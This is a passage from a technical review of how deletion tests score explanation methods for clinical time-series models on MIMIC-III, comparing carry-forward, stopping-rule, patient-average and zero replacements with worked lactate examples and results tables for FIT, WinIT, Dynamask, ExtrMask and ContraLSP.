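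The rule can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose a patient in the same toy model has a lactate of 8.0 for six hours and then 6.0 for six hours. The patient is improving but still very ill, and the predicted risk is 0.953. An explanation flags the first 6.0. Carry-forward to the end replaces that value and all later ones with 8.0, which raises the risk to 0.982. Replacing the same values with the population mean of 2.0 lowers the risk to 0.731. The 6.0 therefore counts as mildly reassuring under carry-forward but as a major cause of the high risk under mean replacement. Both results are correct, since 6.0 is better than 8.0 and much worse than 2.0.

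Because of this reversal, if the patient later died, removing the 6.0 raises their predicted risk relative to the survivors, which can leave the AUC unchanged or improve it. Measured by AUC drop, an explanation that flags the 6.0 because it is dangerously high would then gain no credit or lose some. Prediction change ignores direction, so it would give the explanation a small positive score of 0.029.

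Tonekaboni and colleagues selected patients whose predicted risk moved by more than 0.85, which probably hides much of this weakness. These patients are likely to have readings that changed sharply, so the previous value differs from the flagged one. Patients who arrived gravely ill and stayed that way would rarely be selected, yet they are the ones most likely to have readings that are far from normal but barely change.

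The objection also affects comparisons between explanation methods. Integrated Gradients with the population mean as its baseline assigns a high attribution to a steadily high lactate in every hour, which fairly describes a model that responds to high lactate. Carry-forward scores nearly all of those attributions at zero. Some of the gap between Integrated Gradients and FIT in the top-50 test may come from this difference rather than from errors in the attributions, but the published results do not separate the two.

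### The first measurement

Under carry-forward, an explanation can still get credit for flagging a persistent danger if the danger began during the record. If lactate rises from 1.8 to 4.2 at hour 4 and stays there, flagging hour 4 removes the whole plateau. If the patient arrives with a high lactate, the explanation can get this credit only by flagging hour 0, where the evaluator needs a default because there is no earlier value to carry forward.

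Tonekaboni and colleagues do not specify a default value for when there is no earlier measurement to carry forward. For imputation, Lipton and colleagues use the median of all training measurements. The default matters more in a deletion test, because when hour 0 is flagged, carry-forward to the end copies the default into every cell of the column. In the earlier example, the patient's lactate is 4.0 for all 12 hours and the predicted risk is 0.5. With a default of 2.0, flagging hour 0 turns the whole column into 2.0, and the risk falls by 0.381. Flagging any other hour changes nothing, because the value carried forward is also 4.0. The model weights all 12 hours equally, but an explanation that flags hour 0 scores very high and one that flags any of the other 11 hours scores zero.

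At hour 0, the test therefore does measure level. An evaluator who instead leaves first-hour values unchanged would remove the patient's starting condition from the test. Two laboratories could follow the same written rule, treat hour 0 differently and get different rankings of explanation methods, particularly if some methods flag early hours more often than others.

### "What did this new reading add?"

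When a set of blood results arrives and a warning system's risk estimate jumps from a moderate level, the doctor wants to know which result caused the jump. Holding each variable at its previous value shows what the model would have predicted without the new result, so an explanation that does well under this test is useful for answering that question. The title of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper, *What went wrong and when?*, describes the same situation.

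FIT and the carry-forward test can disagree about which reading matters, even though the test might seem to favour FIT because FIT also uses hour-to-hour shifts in the prediction. A reviewer of Tonekaboni and colleagues' paper on FIT described a model whose prediction changes only when a variable equals 1 in two consecutive hours. On the reviewer's analysis, FIT gives all the credit to the second 1, because the prediction moves at that moment, and none to the first. The carry-forward test credits only the first 1. Replacing the second 1 with the value before it leaves a 1 in place, so the prediction stays the same, while replacing the first 1 restores a 0 and cancels the effect. FIT's ranking for such a model would therefore fail the carry-forward test, which Tonekaboni and colleagues chose for evaluating FIT.

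The same reviewer gave drugs as a practical example, since many have a negligible immediate effect and a large later one. A carry-forward test can detect a delayed effect if the evaluator measures the prediction late enough, because the edit stays in place for all later hours. FIT measures immediate shifts, so it would tend to miss the reading that caused the delayed effect.

Other clinical questions need a different replacement. A doctor who takes over a patient in the morning may ask why the model has rated the patient as high-risk all night. Answering that requires a comparison with a normal lactate, so the previous hour's value won't work if it was high too. A doctor deciding whether to order a lab test wants to know what the model would predict if nobody had ever run it, which means removing all its results and the record that staff took the measurements. Another reviewer of Tonekaboni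 and colleagues' paper considered the performance test "of limited utility in practice" for clinical use, and asked for plots of importance scores over patients' records with comments on their clinical relevance. Such plots would show whether a method had flagged a rising lactate or one that had been high since admission, which a single drop in AUC can't show.

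## How many later values to replace

An evaluator who uses carry-forward has to choose a stopping point as well as a value. If a patient's lactate rises at hour 4, the evaluator can hold it at the old level for one hour, until the next blood test, or until the end of the record. For the invented patient, the longest of these edits changed the risk more than five times as much as the shortest. In the paper that introduced WinIT, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Leung and colleagues always inserted the reading before the flagged one and varied how many later cells received it.

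### Three stopping rules

For each flagged cell at hour $t$, **END** (carry-forward to the end) replaces the variable's values at hour $t$ and every later hour with its value at hour $t-1$.

**STD**, named after the standard deviation, stops when the variable has clearly moved.

1. Write the earlier value into hour $t$, as in END.
2. Go to the next hour and compare its original value with the original value at hour $t$.
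3. If the two differ by no more than $\alpha$ standard deviations, replace this value too and go on to the following hour. If they differ by more, stop and leave the rest of the record alone.
4. Repeat for each flagged cell.

**STD-BAL**, the balanced version, fixes the number of cells to replace instead of the number of flags.

1. Choose a total, $n_m$.
2. Apply STD to the cell with the highest attribution and count the cells it replaces.
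3. Continue down the ranking until the count reaches $n_m$.

Leung and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their experiments. If $\alpha$ were very large, STD would never stop early and would be identical to END. If $\alpha$ were 0, STD would stop at the first hour with a different value. For a forward-filled laboratory test, that hour is usually the time of the next blood sample, so the result matches delete and refill. For heart rate, which changes almost every hour, STD would usually replace a single cell.

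The invented lactate record shows what the stopping point does. Suppose one standard deviation is 1.5 mmol/L.

| Flagged hour | Original value | Change in risk, END | Change in risk, STD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1.8 | 0.239 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 4.2 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Under END, an explanation that flags hour 1, which holds only a copy of a normal result, scores as well as one that flags hour 4, because an edit starting at hour 1 also erases the rise at hour 4. STD separates the two explanations in this example. When hour 1 is flagged, STD stops at hour 4 because 4.2 is more than 1.5 above 1.8, so that explanation earns no credit. When hour 4 is flagged, STD continues to the end because 4.0 is close to 4.2.

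### Early flags and late flags

The number of cells that END replaces depends heavily on when the flags fall. For example, suppose an explanation flags 50 cells in the usual table of 28 variables over 48 hours. If the flags cover the last two hours of 25 variables, END replaces only those 50 cells. If they cover hours 1 and 2 of the same variables, it replaces 1,175 cells, or 87% of the table. Leung and colleagues call this an unfair advantage for methods that flag early hours.

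An explanation could do well on this test without examining the model. Flagging hour 1 of every variable uses 28 of the 50 flags and holds every variable at its first-hour value for the whole record. The model would then have only the patient's condition on arrival, and its AUC would probably fall a long way. Leung and colleagues did not test such a dummy explanation, so nobody knows how it would have ranked against the real methods.

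END still suits a lasting change, since the later values repeat the flagged one. But it treats every flagged value as the start of a lasting change, even if the value changed again an hour later for unrelated reasons.

STD reduces the advantage of early flags but does not eliminate it. A variable that stays within one standard deviation for the whole record never triggers the stop, so STD and END treat it identically. How often this happens depends on whether the evaluator uses the standard deviation across patients or within each patient's record, which Leung and colleagues do not specify. Creatinine, for instance, differs greatly between patients but may hardly change in one patient over two days. Most such records would never trigger the stop if the evaluator used the standard deviation across patients, but many would if the evaluator used the patient's own.

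STD can also stop too soon. Suppose lactate climbs from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 6 in successive hours, and an explanation flags the 3 as the start of the climb. With a threshold of 1.5, STD replaces the 3 and the 4 with 2, then stops at the 5. The edit delays the climb by two hours but leaves the most dangerous values, 5 and 6, in the record. It also creates a one-hour jump from 2 to 5 that the patient never had, so some of the model's response may come from the jump.

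STD-BAL prevents a method from winning by replacing more cells than its competitors. It also helps methods whose flags cluster in neighbouring hours, because the evaluator moves down the ranking until it has replaced the required total of cells. A flag inside a stretch that the evaluator has already replaced therefore doesn't reduce the number of cells replaced, as it would in a test with 50 flags.

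But replacing the same total number of cells for every explanation also biases the test because, as Leung and colleagues point out, it removes less of any information that is spread over many hours. Suppose the total is 50 cells and one explanation's top finding is a lactate plateau lasting 40 hours. Removing the plateau uses 40 cells and leaves 10 for that explanation's other findings. If another explanation's findings are brief episodes of two hours each, 25 of them are removed. The second explanation may then score better, even if each episode matters only a little and the plateau matters a lot.

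### Why gradient methods favour recent hours

These biases affect real comparisons because explanation methods differ in the hours they flag. Leung and colleagues counted the replaced cells at each hour in the top-50 test. Integrated Gradients led to replacements mostly in recent hours under all three rules, and GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT had similar patterns. Feature occlusion and its augmented variant tended to flag earlier hours. FIT often flagged many variables in the same hour, while WinIT's and Dynamask's flags were more spread out.

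Leung and colleagues attribute the late flags to vanishing gradients. In a recurrent network, the sensitivity of the final prediction to an early value is a product with one factor for each hour in between. If each factor is 0.9, a gap of 40 hours reduces the sensitivity to $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%, of its original size.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested this on simulated data in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They generated 100-step series of noise, except for one block of informative values, and trained an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, to distinguish two classes. With the block in the middle of the series, the network classified 98.6% of cases correctly, so it must have used the block, but the overlap between its gradients and the informative values was 0.000. A modified network with a direct path from every earlier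 step to the output reached 0.124 on the same measure. With the block at the start, the ordinary LSTM classified only 53.4% of cases correctly, which is about chance level. Its gradients missed the block there too, but this doesn't show a failure of the explanation, because the network had not learned to use the block.

Ismail and colleagues measured plain gradients and took them to represent more complex gradient methods. Integrated Gradients is probably less affected. Its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline, so it has to distribute that difference among the inputs even when the gradient at the patient's record is close to zero.

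A preference for recent hours can also be correct. If a network retains little information from hour 5, a faithful explanation should give that hour a low score. Enguehard's masking experiment, in which the last 12 values decided the prediction for patients the model predicted would die, suggests that some mortality models work this way. For such a model, END makes the wrong explanation look good. When an explanation flags an early hour, END also replaces values in the late hours that the model relies on, so the explanation gets credit for hours it never flagged. An explanation that flags the late hours gets credit only for those few cells.

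### Scores under END

For the hospital experiment, Leung and colleagues prepared the data as Tonekaboni and colleagues had and trained a one-layer GRU with 200 hidden units to predict death. They split the training data into five folds and averaged the results across them. The model had an AUC of 0.81 on the test patients. The main comparison used END, to match the earlier work.

| Explanation method | AUC drop, top 5% | AUC drop, top 50 | Prediction change, top 50 |
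|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.098 ± 0.008 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.079 ± 0.004 |
| Dynamask | 0.068 ± 0.004 | 0.082 ± 0.007 | 0.076 ± 0.004 |
| FIT | 0.066 ± 0.007 | 0.073 ± 0.007 | 0.070 ± 0.003 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.047 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.008 | 0.057 ± 0.004 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.066 ± 0.007 | 0.060 ± 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.025 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.029 ± 0.002 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.022 ± 0.004 | 0.021 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
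| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |

WinIT is clearly ahead on AUC drop. On prediction change in the top-50 test, its lead over Dynamask is 0.003, which is less than the variation between folds. The ± figures show how much the results vary with the training data, but not how much they would vary with a different set of test patients.

Dynamask's rank also depends on how the software breaks ties. Its scores are almost all close to 0 or 1, so many cells are tied, and the order of tied cells determines which enter the top 50. If the software orders them by position in the table, early hours could come first, which would improve Dynamask's result on END. Leung and colleagues analyse ties on simulated data, where handling them differently lowers one of Dynamask's scores from 0.278 to 0.038, but they don't discuss how ties affect the hospital test.

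The three gradient methods score less than a third as much as feature occlusion in the top-50 test. END's bias may explain part of this gap, but not all of it. In the original cutoff test by Tonekaboni and colleagues, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients all ranked ahead of feature occlusion. If that test also used END, as Leung and colleagues believe, the same stopping rule produced opposite rankings with two different trained models.

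Absolute scores have also been unstable. In the 2021 version of the WinIT work, Rooke and colleagues reported a top-50 AUC drop of 0.188 for WinIT and 0.138 for FIT. By 2023, WinIT's score had fallen to 0.099 and FIT's to 0.073. WinIT's score was 1.36 times FIT's in both versions, even though both scores nearly halved. But in the top-5% test, the ratio shrank from 2.47 to about 1.5. The researchers had changed how WinIT computes its scores between the two versions, so the stopping rule is not responsible for these differences.

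### Scores under STD and STD-BAL

WinIT's AUC drop in the top-50 test is 0.099 under END but 0.076 under STD, so nearly a quarter of its END score came from replacing values after the variable had moved by more than one standard deviation. In the top-5% test, the AUC drop is 0.098 under END and 0.078 under STD.

Leung and colleagues plotted the results of all eight methods under each rule, alongside the number of cells replaced. WinIT ranked first under all three rules. The gradient methods' performance relative to the removal-based methods (FIT and the two forms of occlusion) was different under END than under the other two rules. Leung and colleagues attribute this difference to END's penalty on methods that favour recent hours.

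They also report that each method's AUC drop was highest under END. If so, Integrated Gradients scored at most about 0.020 under STD and STD-BAL, and its relative position could have improved only because the removal-based methods lost more. This fits how the rules work, since the gap between END and STD depends on where an edit starts. An edit that starts at hour 46 has almost no later cells to replace, so the two rules replace nearly the same cells. An edit that starts at hour 5 can cover 43 cells under END and perhaps three or four under STD. A large part of feature occlusion's lead under END therefore probably came from replacing cells it had not flagged.

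WinIT's lead under STD is harder to determine. Leung and colleagues tested three versions of WinIT that measure the change in prediction differently. These had top-50 scores of 0.072, 0.072 and 0.076, and they report that all three beat every comparison method. Every other method therefore scored below 0.072, so Dynamask must have lost at least 0.010 from its END score of 0.082. They also compared two ways of combining WinIT's scores over time, and taking the mean gave 0.076 while taking the maximum gave 0.063. They adopted the better-scoring option in both comparisons, so to some extent they tuned WinIT on the same kind of test they then used to rank it. The gap between mean and maximum, 0.013, is not much smaller than WinIT's lead of 0.017 over Dynamask under END.

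Leung and colleagues repeated the top-50 test with all three rules on three more models: an LSTM (AUC 0.797), a three-layer GRU (0.793) and a convolutional network (0.746). They report that the explanation methods followed a similar trend on each. The convolutional network is the most informative because it does not pass a summary from hour to hour, so its gradients should not vanish in the same way. If gradient methods favour recent hours on this network too, vanishing gradients are not the only cause, and the models may simply depend on recent data.

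### Reporting several rules together

Leung and colleagues recommend using several of these rules together, as part of a broader set of tests. This is sensible because the rules fail in different ways. An explanation that ranks first only under END may do so because of early flags, and one that ranks first only under STD-BAL may do so because of short episodes. WinIT's first place under all three can't be due to the number of replaced cells, because STD-BAL makes that number roughly equal for every method.

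The plots of replaced cells are at least as useful as the extra rules. If two methods have the same AUC drop but one needed 1,000 replacements and the other 60, a reader should know that before choosing between them. Another check would be to keep the hours each explanation flags but choose the variables at random. The resulting score would show how much of the original score came from timing alone.

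The threshold of one standard deviation is convenient, but it has no clinical or statistical argument behind it, and Leung and colleagues do not report results for any other. A rise in potassium of one standard deviation may be an emergency, while the same relative change in another variable may mean little. They also don't give the total they used for STD-BAL, although the bias against long-lasting information depends on it. A 40-hour plateau fits within a total of 500 cells but only barely within 50. Their released code includes a notebook that reproduces the figures, so other researchers could vary both settings.

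When the rules disagree, evaluators have no agreed way to choose between their results. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rules insert the previous value. With that replacement, an explanation gets almost no credit for flagging a persistently dangerous reading after hour 0, however many stopping points are added.

Another concern is that the same researchers designed the explanation method and two of the three tests. WinIT and the tests share a basic operation, which is to remove one variable over a run of consecutive hours. If $R(a,b)$ is the change in the prediction at hour $b$ after removing the variable from hour $a$ through hour $b$, WinIT scores hour $a$ as

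$$R(a,b) - R(a+1,b),$$

and averages this over a window of later predictions, ten hours long in the main experiments. WinIT draws its replacements from a generative model instead of repeating the last value, but a method that looks for runs whose removal matters has a natural advantage in a test that removes runs.

The subtraction makes WinIT more discriminating than END. If the removed lactate values are replaced by the last value before them, as in the tests, removing hours 4 to 11 changes the final risk by 0.239 and removing hours 5 to 11 changes it by 0.015, so WinIT gives hour 4 the difference, 0.224. Removing hours 3 to 11 also changes the risk by 0.239, so hour 3 receives 0, whereas END would give it the full 0.239. An evaluator could apply the same subtraction in a deletion test of single flags, although it is less clear how to do so with 50 flags at once.

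Simulated data can be used to check the methods without any of the three rules. Leung and colleagues modified the spike simulation of Tonekaboni and colleagues so that the label changes two steps after the spike, then measured how well each method's scores singled out the spike, where 1 is perfect. WinIT scored 0.996 and DeepLIFT 0.883, but augmented occlusion scored only 0.005 and FIT 0.002. WinIT's creators designed this simulation too, and WinIT is meant to find delayed effects. On the more complex state simulation, which came from Tonekaboni and colleagues, WinIT scored 0.260, FIT 0.230 and DeepLIFT only 0.022. WinIT therefore has support from outside the deletion tests. However, DeepLIFT beat FIT in one simulation and lost to it in the other, so neither simulation can settle whether the gradient methods are really the worst on hospital data, where they ranked last under END.

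## Replacing with the patient's average or with zero

In 2021 Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the MIMIC-III mortality experiment of Tonekaboni and colleagues to evaluate Dynamask, but they changed the replacement rule. Instead of carrying an earlier value forward, they replaced each flagged value with that patient's own average for the variable:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} x_{s,i}, \qquad T = 48 \text{ hours}.$$

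Only the flagged cells change, so the evaluator no longer has to choose a stopping point. Crabbé and van der Schaar explain why replacing important values should change the prediction, but not why they chose the average. Two years later, Enguehard ran the same kind of test once with averages and once with zeros, and later comparisons kept both.

### The Dynamask test

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a GRU with 200 hidden units on 31 inputs per hour. They varied the fraction of cells removed, ran the experiment three times and scored the results in two ways. Accuracy is the share of patients whose classification stays the same, where a predicted risk of 0.5 or more counts as a predicted death. Enguehard took this measure from them, so his accuracy figures also describe agreement with the model's original output. Cross-entropy is the average of

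$$-\ln p_c(\tilde{x}),$$

where $c$ is the class the model originally chose and $p_c(\tilde{x})$ is the probability it gives that class after the replacement.

This cross-entropy is above zero even before any values are replaced. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.10 contributes $-\ln 0.90 = 0.105$. If the replacement raises the risk to 0.40, the contribution grows to 0.511, although the classification is still "survives". If the risk falls to 0.05, the contribution shrinks to 0.051. A replacement that increases the predicted probability of the original class therefore lowers the score, even though the prediction has changed.

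Crabbé and van der Schaar plotted both scores and found that replacing the values Dynamask selected had the largest effect. Enguehard repeated the test with the same replacement rule and did not get this result. With 20% of cells removed, Dynamask's cross-entropy was 0.097, the same as DeepLIFT's, and its accuracy of 0.990 was worse than that of every other comparison method except LIME. Enguehard attributes some differences from the original results to problems in Dynamask's first implementation. The settings may also have differed. For the clinical test, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted each mask to highlight 10% of the cells, so a test that removes more than 10% has to include cells whose scores the fitting had pushed toward zero.

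### Does high accuracy show that the altered patients are realistic?

Crabbé and van der Schaar defend using the average because accuracy is high after replacement, which they take to suggest that the average "rarely produces a counterfactual input". In work on explanations, a counterfactual is usually an altered input that the model classifies differently. By that definition, the claim is true but adds nothing, because accuracy already measures how many classifications changed.

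Accuracy can't support a claim that the altered patients remain realistic, because a model can give an impossible record the same classification as the original, particularly when one class is much more common. If a model predicts death for 5% of patients and a replacement changes all of those predictions to survival, accuracy measured against the original predictions would still be 0.95.

The defence also conflicts with the purpose of the test, in which lower accuracy is supposed to mean that an explanation found important values. If replacing the highest-ranked values with the average rarely changes classifications, the model may not depend on those values, or the average may preserve most of their information.

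### What the average leaves behind

The average keeps the patient's overall level and removes the timing. For a model that adds up its inputs, with weight $w_t$ at hour $t$, replacing every value of one variable with its average $\bar{x}$ lowers the sum by

$$\sum_t w_t(x_t-\bar{x}) = \sum_t (w_t-\bar{w})(x_t-\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. The result depends on whether the patient's high values fall in the hours to which the model gives most weight. If the model weights all hours equally, the result is exactly zero.

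The invented lactate patient's 12 hourly values average 3.33, and the model predicts a risk of 0.339. Replacing all 12 values with 3.33 leaves the risk unchanged, which hides the model's dependence on lactate, its only input. Replacing them with the population mean of 2.0 lowers the risk to 0.119. A second hypothetical model uses only the last four hours, when lactate was 4.0, and predicts a risk of 0.5. Replacing the values with the patient's average lowers this to 0.339, because it removes the information that lactate was high late in the record. The population mean again gives 0.119.

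The patient's average includes the values that the evaluator is trying to remove, as in the earlier lactate example. If a patient's heart rate is 140 for ten hours and 90 for the other 38, replacing the fast episode with the average of 100.4 leaves about a fifth of the rise.

Four of the 31 inputs in these benchmarks never change for a given patient: age, sex, ethnicity and whether this is the patient's first admission to intensive care. Replacing them with the patient's average leaves them the same, so it can't remove a patient's age. They fill 192 of the 1,488 cells, and a 20% test removes about 298. If an explanation ranks all four at the top, nearly two thirds of the removals change nothing. If the model relies heavily on age, a correct explanation could score poorly for that reason alone.

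### What zero means in these benchmarks

Zero is the population mean in all three clinical evaluations covered here. Crabbé and van der Schaar standardised every variable, and Enguehard states that his zeros equal the dataset average. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), which introduces the ContraLSP method, uses the data processing of Tonekaboni and colleagues, who also scaled each variable to mean 0 and variance 1.

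The population here is intensive care patients, so zero does not represent a healthy person. It gives the patient the reading of an average patient in the unit. For one cell, the difference between the original value and the population mean $\mu$ has two parts:

$$x_t-\mu = (x_t-\bar{x}) + (\bar{x}-\mu).$$

Replacing values with the patient's time-average removes only the first part, the departure from the patient's usual level. Replacing them with zero also removes the second part, how far that usual level is from everyone else's. This is why replacing the steadily high lactate in the earlier example had an effect with zero but none with the average.

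Replacing a standardised value with zero moves it to the population mean, so abnormal values dominate the score. If a model gives two variables the same weight on the standardised scale, replacing a value three standard deviations from the mean changes the sum three times as much as replacing a value one standard deviation away. An explanation method might score fairly well by flagging the most abnormal readings without using the model. None of the three evaluations includes a ranking by abnormality as a control.

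A population mean is a plausible value for most vital signs, but not for every input. If sex is coded as two numbers, the mean falls between them, and no patient in the training data has that value. A record in which most variables stay exactly at their means for two days is also unlike any real patient, even though each value is plausible on its own.

On raw data, zero would be much more extreme. If sodium averages 138 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 5, a raw zero is about 28 standard deviations below the mean, so a large change in the prediction would be weak evidence that the removed value mattered. Anyone who reuses a "zero" test needs to check the scaling first.

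### Enguehard's learned replacement

Enguehard objects to using fixed replacements to compute attributions. His example is a series with regular spikes followed by one larger spike that may matter. Replacing a regular spike with an average or a blur breaks the pattern, so the prediction could change and the regular spike could look important. A better replacement would be another regular spike, but a local average can't use a pattern from further back in the series.

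His method, ExtrMask, learns the replacement and the mask together. In the masking formula given earlier, the fixed replacement $r$ becomes $\mathrm{NN}(x)$, the output of a neural network. In the main experiments this is a GRU that reads the record in both directions. With $m$ as the mask and $\tilde{x}$ as the altered record, training minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert \mathrm{NN}(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

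The first term pushes the method to replace as much of the record as possible. The last term keeps the new prediction close to the original. Without the middle term, the network could copy the patient's record into $\mathrm{NN}(x)$ and set the whole mask to zero, which would mark every input as unimportant. The middle term prevents this by pulling the replacements toward zero, which is again the population mean.

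On simulated data with known answers, ExtrMask had a precision score of 0.885, above Dynamask's 0.711 but below LIME's 0.932. Precision is the share of flagged cells that mattered, averaged over many cutoffs. ExtrMask had the highest recall, 0.781, so it found more of the important cells than any other method.

The hospital results give less support to the learned part. The simple version, which always uses the population mean, had a cross-entropy of 0.116 when the test inserted averages and 0.305 when it inserted zeros. The full method scored 0.118 and 0.318, and both gaps are well within the variation between folds. A GRU that runs only forward in time did better than both, with 0.122 and 0.344. Knowledge of later events didn't help, although Enguehard had expected it to.

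Most of ExtrMask's advantage on MIMIC-III therefore comes from something other than learning realistic patterns. In a separate experiment scored with zeros, Enguehard varied the strength of the pull toward zero, $\lambda_2$, while keeping $\lambda_1$ at 1. Reducing $\lambda_2$ from 10 to 0.01 gave the network more freedom to choose its replacements, but cross-entropy fell from 0.372 to 0.186, which is a worse score. This may partly reflect the match between the method's replacements and the zeros in the test, which the next section examines.

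Enguehard's objection also applies to deletion tests. If replacing an unimportant spike with an average can make it look important when a method computes attributions, it can do the same during evaluation. He still scored every method by replacing values with averages or zeros. He says that his test follows earlier work and gives no other reason for these replacements.

*Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) presents a software library that lets evaluators supply their own replacement values to avoid out-of-distribution inputs. They can also draw values from a distribution, add noise, repeat the test and give less weight to altered records that look like outliers. The published hospital comparisons, however, use the two simpler options, the patient's average and zero.

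### Averages and zeros compared

The table gives Enguehard's results with 20% of cells removed. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are multiplied by 100. Each pair shows the score with averages, then with zeros.

| Explanation method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (higher) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Sufficiency (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | 0.981 / 0.943 | 0.118 / 0.318 | 1.53 / 10.9 | −1.19 / −6.94 |
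| GradientSHAP | 0.987 / 0.968 | 0.095 / 0.128 | −0.22 / −0.63 | 0.40 / 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.988 / 0.972 | 0.098 / 0.127 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.22 / −0.76 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.988 / 0.972 | 0.097 / 0.125 | −0.04 / −0.12 | 0.29 / −0.69 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.988 / 0.971 | 0.095 / 0.122 | −0.19 / −0.40 | 0.46 / −0.50 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.989 / 0.972 | 0.098 / 0.121 | 0.05 / −0.07 | 0.19 / −0.46 |
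| RETAIN | 0.989 / 0.971 | 0.093 / see below | −0.38 / −0.80 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Dynamask | 0.990 / 0.975 | 0.097 / 0.106 | 0.02 / −0.13 | 0.30 / 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.996 / 0.983 | 0.094 / 0.093 | −0.07 / −0.52 | 0.34 / −0.22 |

Enguehard's table prints RETAIN's cross-entropy with zeros as 0.0123. This is probably a misprint for 0.123, because the later ContraLSP comparison reports 0.119.

Replacing values with zero changes more classifications than replacing them with the patient's average, for every method. The share rises from 1.3% to 3.2% for GradientSHAP and from 1.9% to 5.7% for ExtrMask. The ranking by accuracy hardly changes, with ExtrMask first, GradientSHAP second and LIME last under both rules.

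Cross-entropy gives a less stable order. With averages, the eight comparison methods all score between 0.093 and 0.098, and each score varies by 0.005 or 0.006 between folds, so the methods can't be ranked reliably. Much of each score is probably there before anything is removed, since a model that gives its chosen class a probability of about 91% already scores 0.095. With zeros, GradientSHAP moves from the middle of the group to second place, and Dynamask falls to second-last. But GradientSHAP's score varies by 0.017, so even its lead over Dynamask is uncertain. LIME is more clearly behind the gradient methods and both forms of occlusion.

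Comprehensiveness, by contrast, rises sharply for ExtrMask when zeros replace averages but falls for all eight comparison methods. A likely reason is that most patients survive and many of the flagged values are abnormal. Replacing an abnormal value with the population mean makes the patient look healthier, which raises the model's predicted probability of survival. Comprehensiveness then becomes negative even though the flagged value did affect the prediction. ExtrMask probably avoids this because it searches for values needed to preserve the model's original prediction, which for a predicted survivor include reassuring ones.

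Replacing with zeros also makes comprehensiveness noisier. With averages, augmented occlusion and Dynamask are ahead of GradientSHAP, feature occlusion and RETAIN by more than the variation between folds. With zeros, those gaps no longer exceed that variation, even though zeros produce larger changes.

The sufficiency test needs the most caution because it replaces 80% of the record. With averages, the replaced values still show how ill the patient usually was. With zeros, most of the record describes an average patient, so the model may become more certain that a survivor will survive. Several methods then get negative scores, which count as good results. An evaluator could check how much of a score comes from the zeros by replacing the entire record, including the flagged values. Enguehard does not report that control.

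Replacing values with others from the patient's own record does not always give near-zero comprehensiveness. Yeo and colleagues, whose networks read only actual measurements, replaced flagged values with the nearest other measurement of the same variable. On one network predicting mortality in MIMIC-III, Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.082 with 20% removed, compared with 0.0002 in Enguehard's test with averages. The replacement rule can't explain the whole gap because the models differ, but the absence of filled copies may explain part of it. Yeo and colleagues' own method scored 0.166 at 20%, 0.200 at 30% and 0.146 at 50%, so a table for one fraction can miss a peak at another. Enguehard also plots results from 10% to 60%, but his numerical comparison covers only 20%.

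### ContraLSP's comparison

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* argues that zeros and means can change the shape of a series so much that it no longer resembles the data. It also argues that blurs and ExtrMask's learned replacements may stay close enough to the original to keep the information they were supposed to remove.

ContraLSP is designed to make a patient's replacement series resemble a different group of patients. A neural network generates replacement series, and an algorithm sorts them into two clusters. Training then moves each replacement toward examples from the other cluster and away from its nearest neighbours in its own. The algorithm uses only the series, without labels, so the clusters need not match the model's predictions of death and survival. The paper acknowledges that these counterfactuals may not be strong enough.

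The ContraLSP paper checks whether replacements look realistic by estimating the log-likelihood of each kind under the distribution of the original data. On one set of simulated series, this was −25.2 for zeros, −30.8 for means, −23.3 for ContraLSP and −22.5 for ExtrMask, where higher (less negative) values mean more typical replacements. These series fluctuate around zero by design, which gives zero an advantage it may not have in a hospital record. The paper does not report the same check for MIMIC-III.

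They nevertheless inserted averages and zeros for the hospital evaluation because, they say, Enguehard did so. The main results, again with 20% of cells removed, are as follows.

| Score | ContraLSP, averages | ExtrMask, averages | ContraLSP, zeros | ExtrMask, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.982 ± 0.003 | 0.928 ± 0.020 | 0.943 ± 0.007 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 ± 0.007 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.357 ± 0.044 | 0.318 ± 0.051 |
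| Comprehensiveness × 100 | 2.39 ± 0.18 | 1.54 ± 0.40 | 17.4 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 2.1 |
| Sufficiency × 100 | −1.79 ± 0.10 | −1.16 ± 0.36 | −6.64 ± 0.32 | −6.94 ± 0.53 |

ContraLSP has the better mean score in seven of the eight comparisons. The two methods' ranges overlap in all but three: comprehensiveness under both rules, and sufficiency when values are replaced with the patient's average. ExtrMask leads on sufficiency when values are replaced with zero, but its lead is small enough that it could be noise. The evidence for ContraLSP is therefore good on comprehensiveness and weak on accuracy and cross-entropy.

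Both methods are far ahead of the others, whose order again depends on the score. FIT changes only 0.4% of classifications with averages and 1.3% with zeros, which puts it near the bottom on accuracy. It still ranks third on comprehensiveness under both rules, because accuracy counts only predictions that cross 0.5, while comprehensiveness also includes smaller changes.

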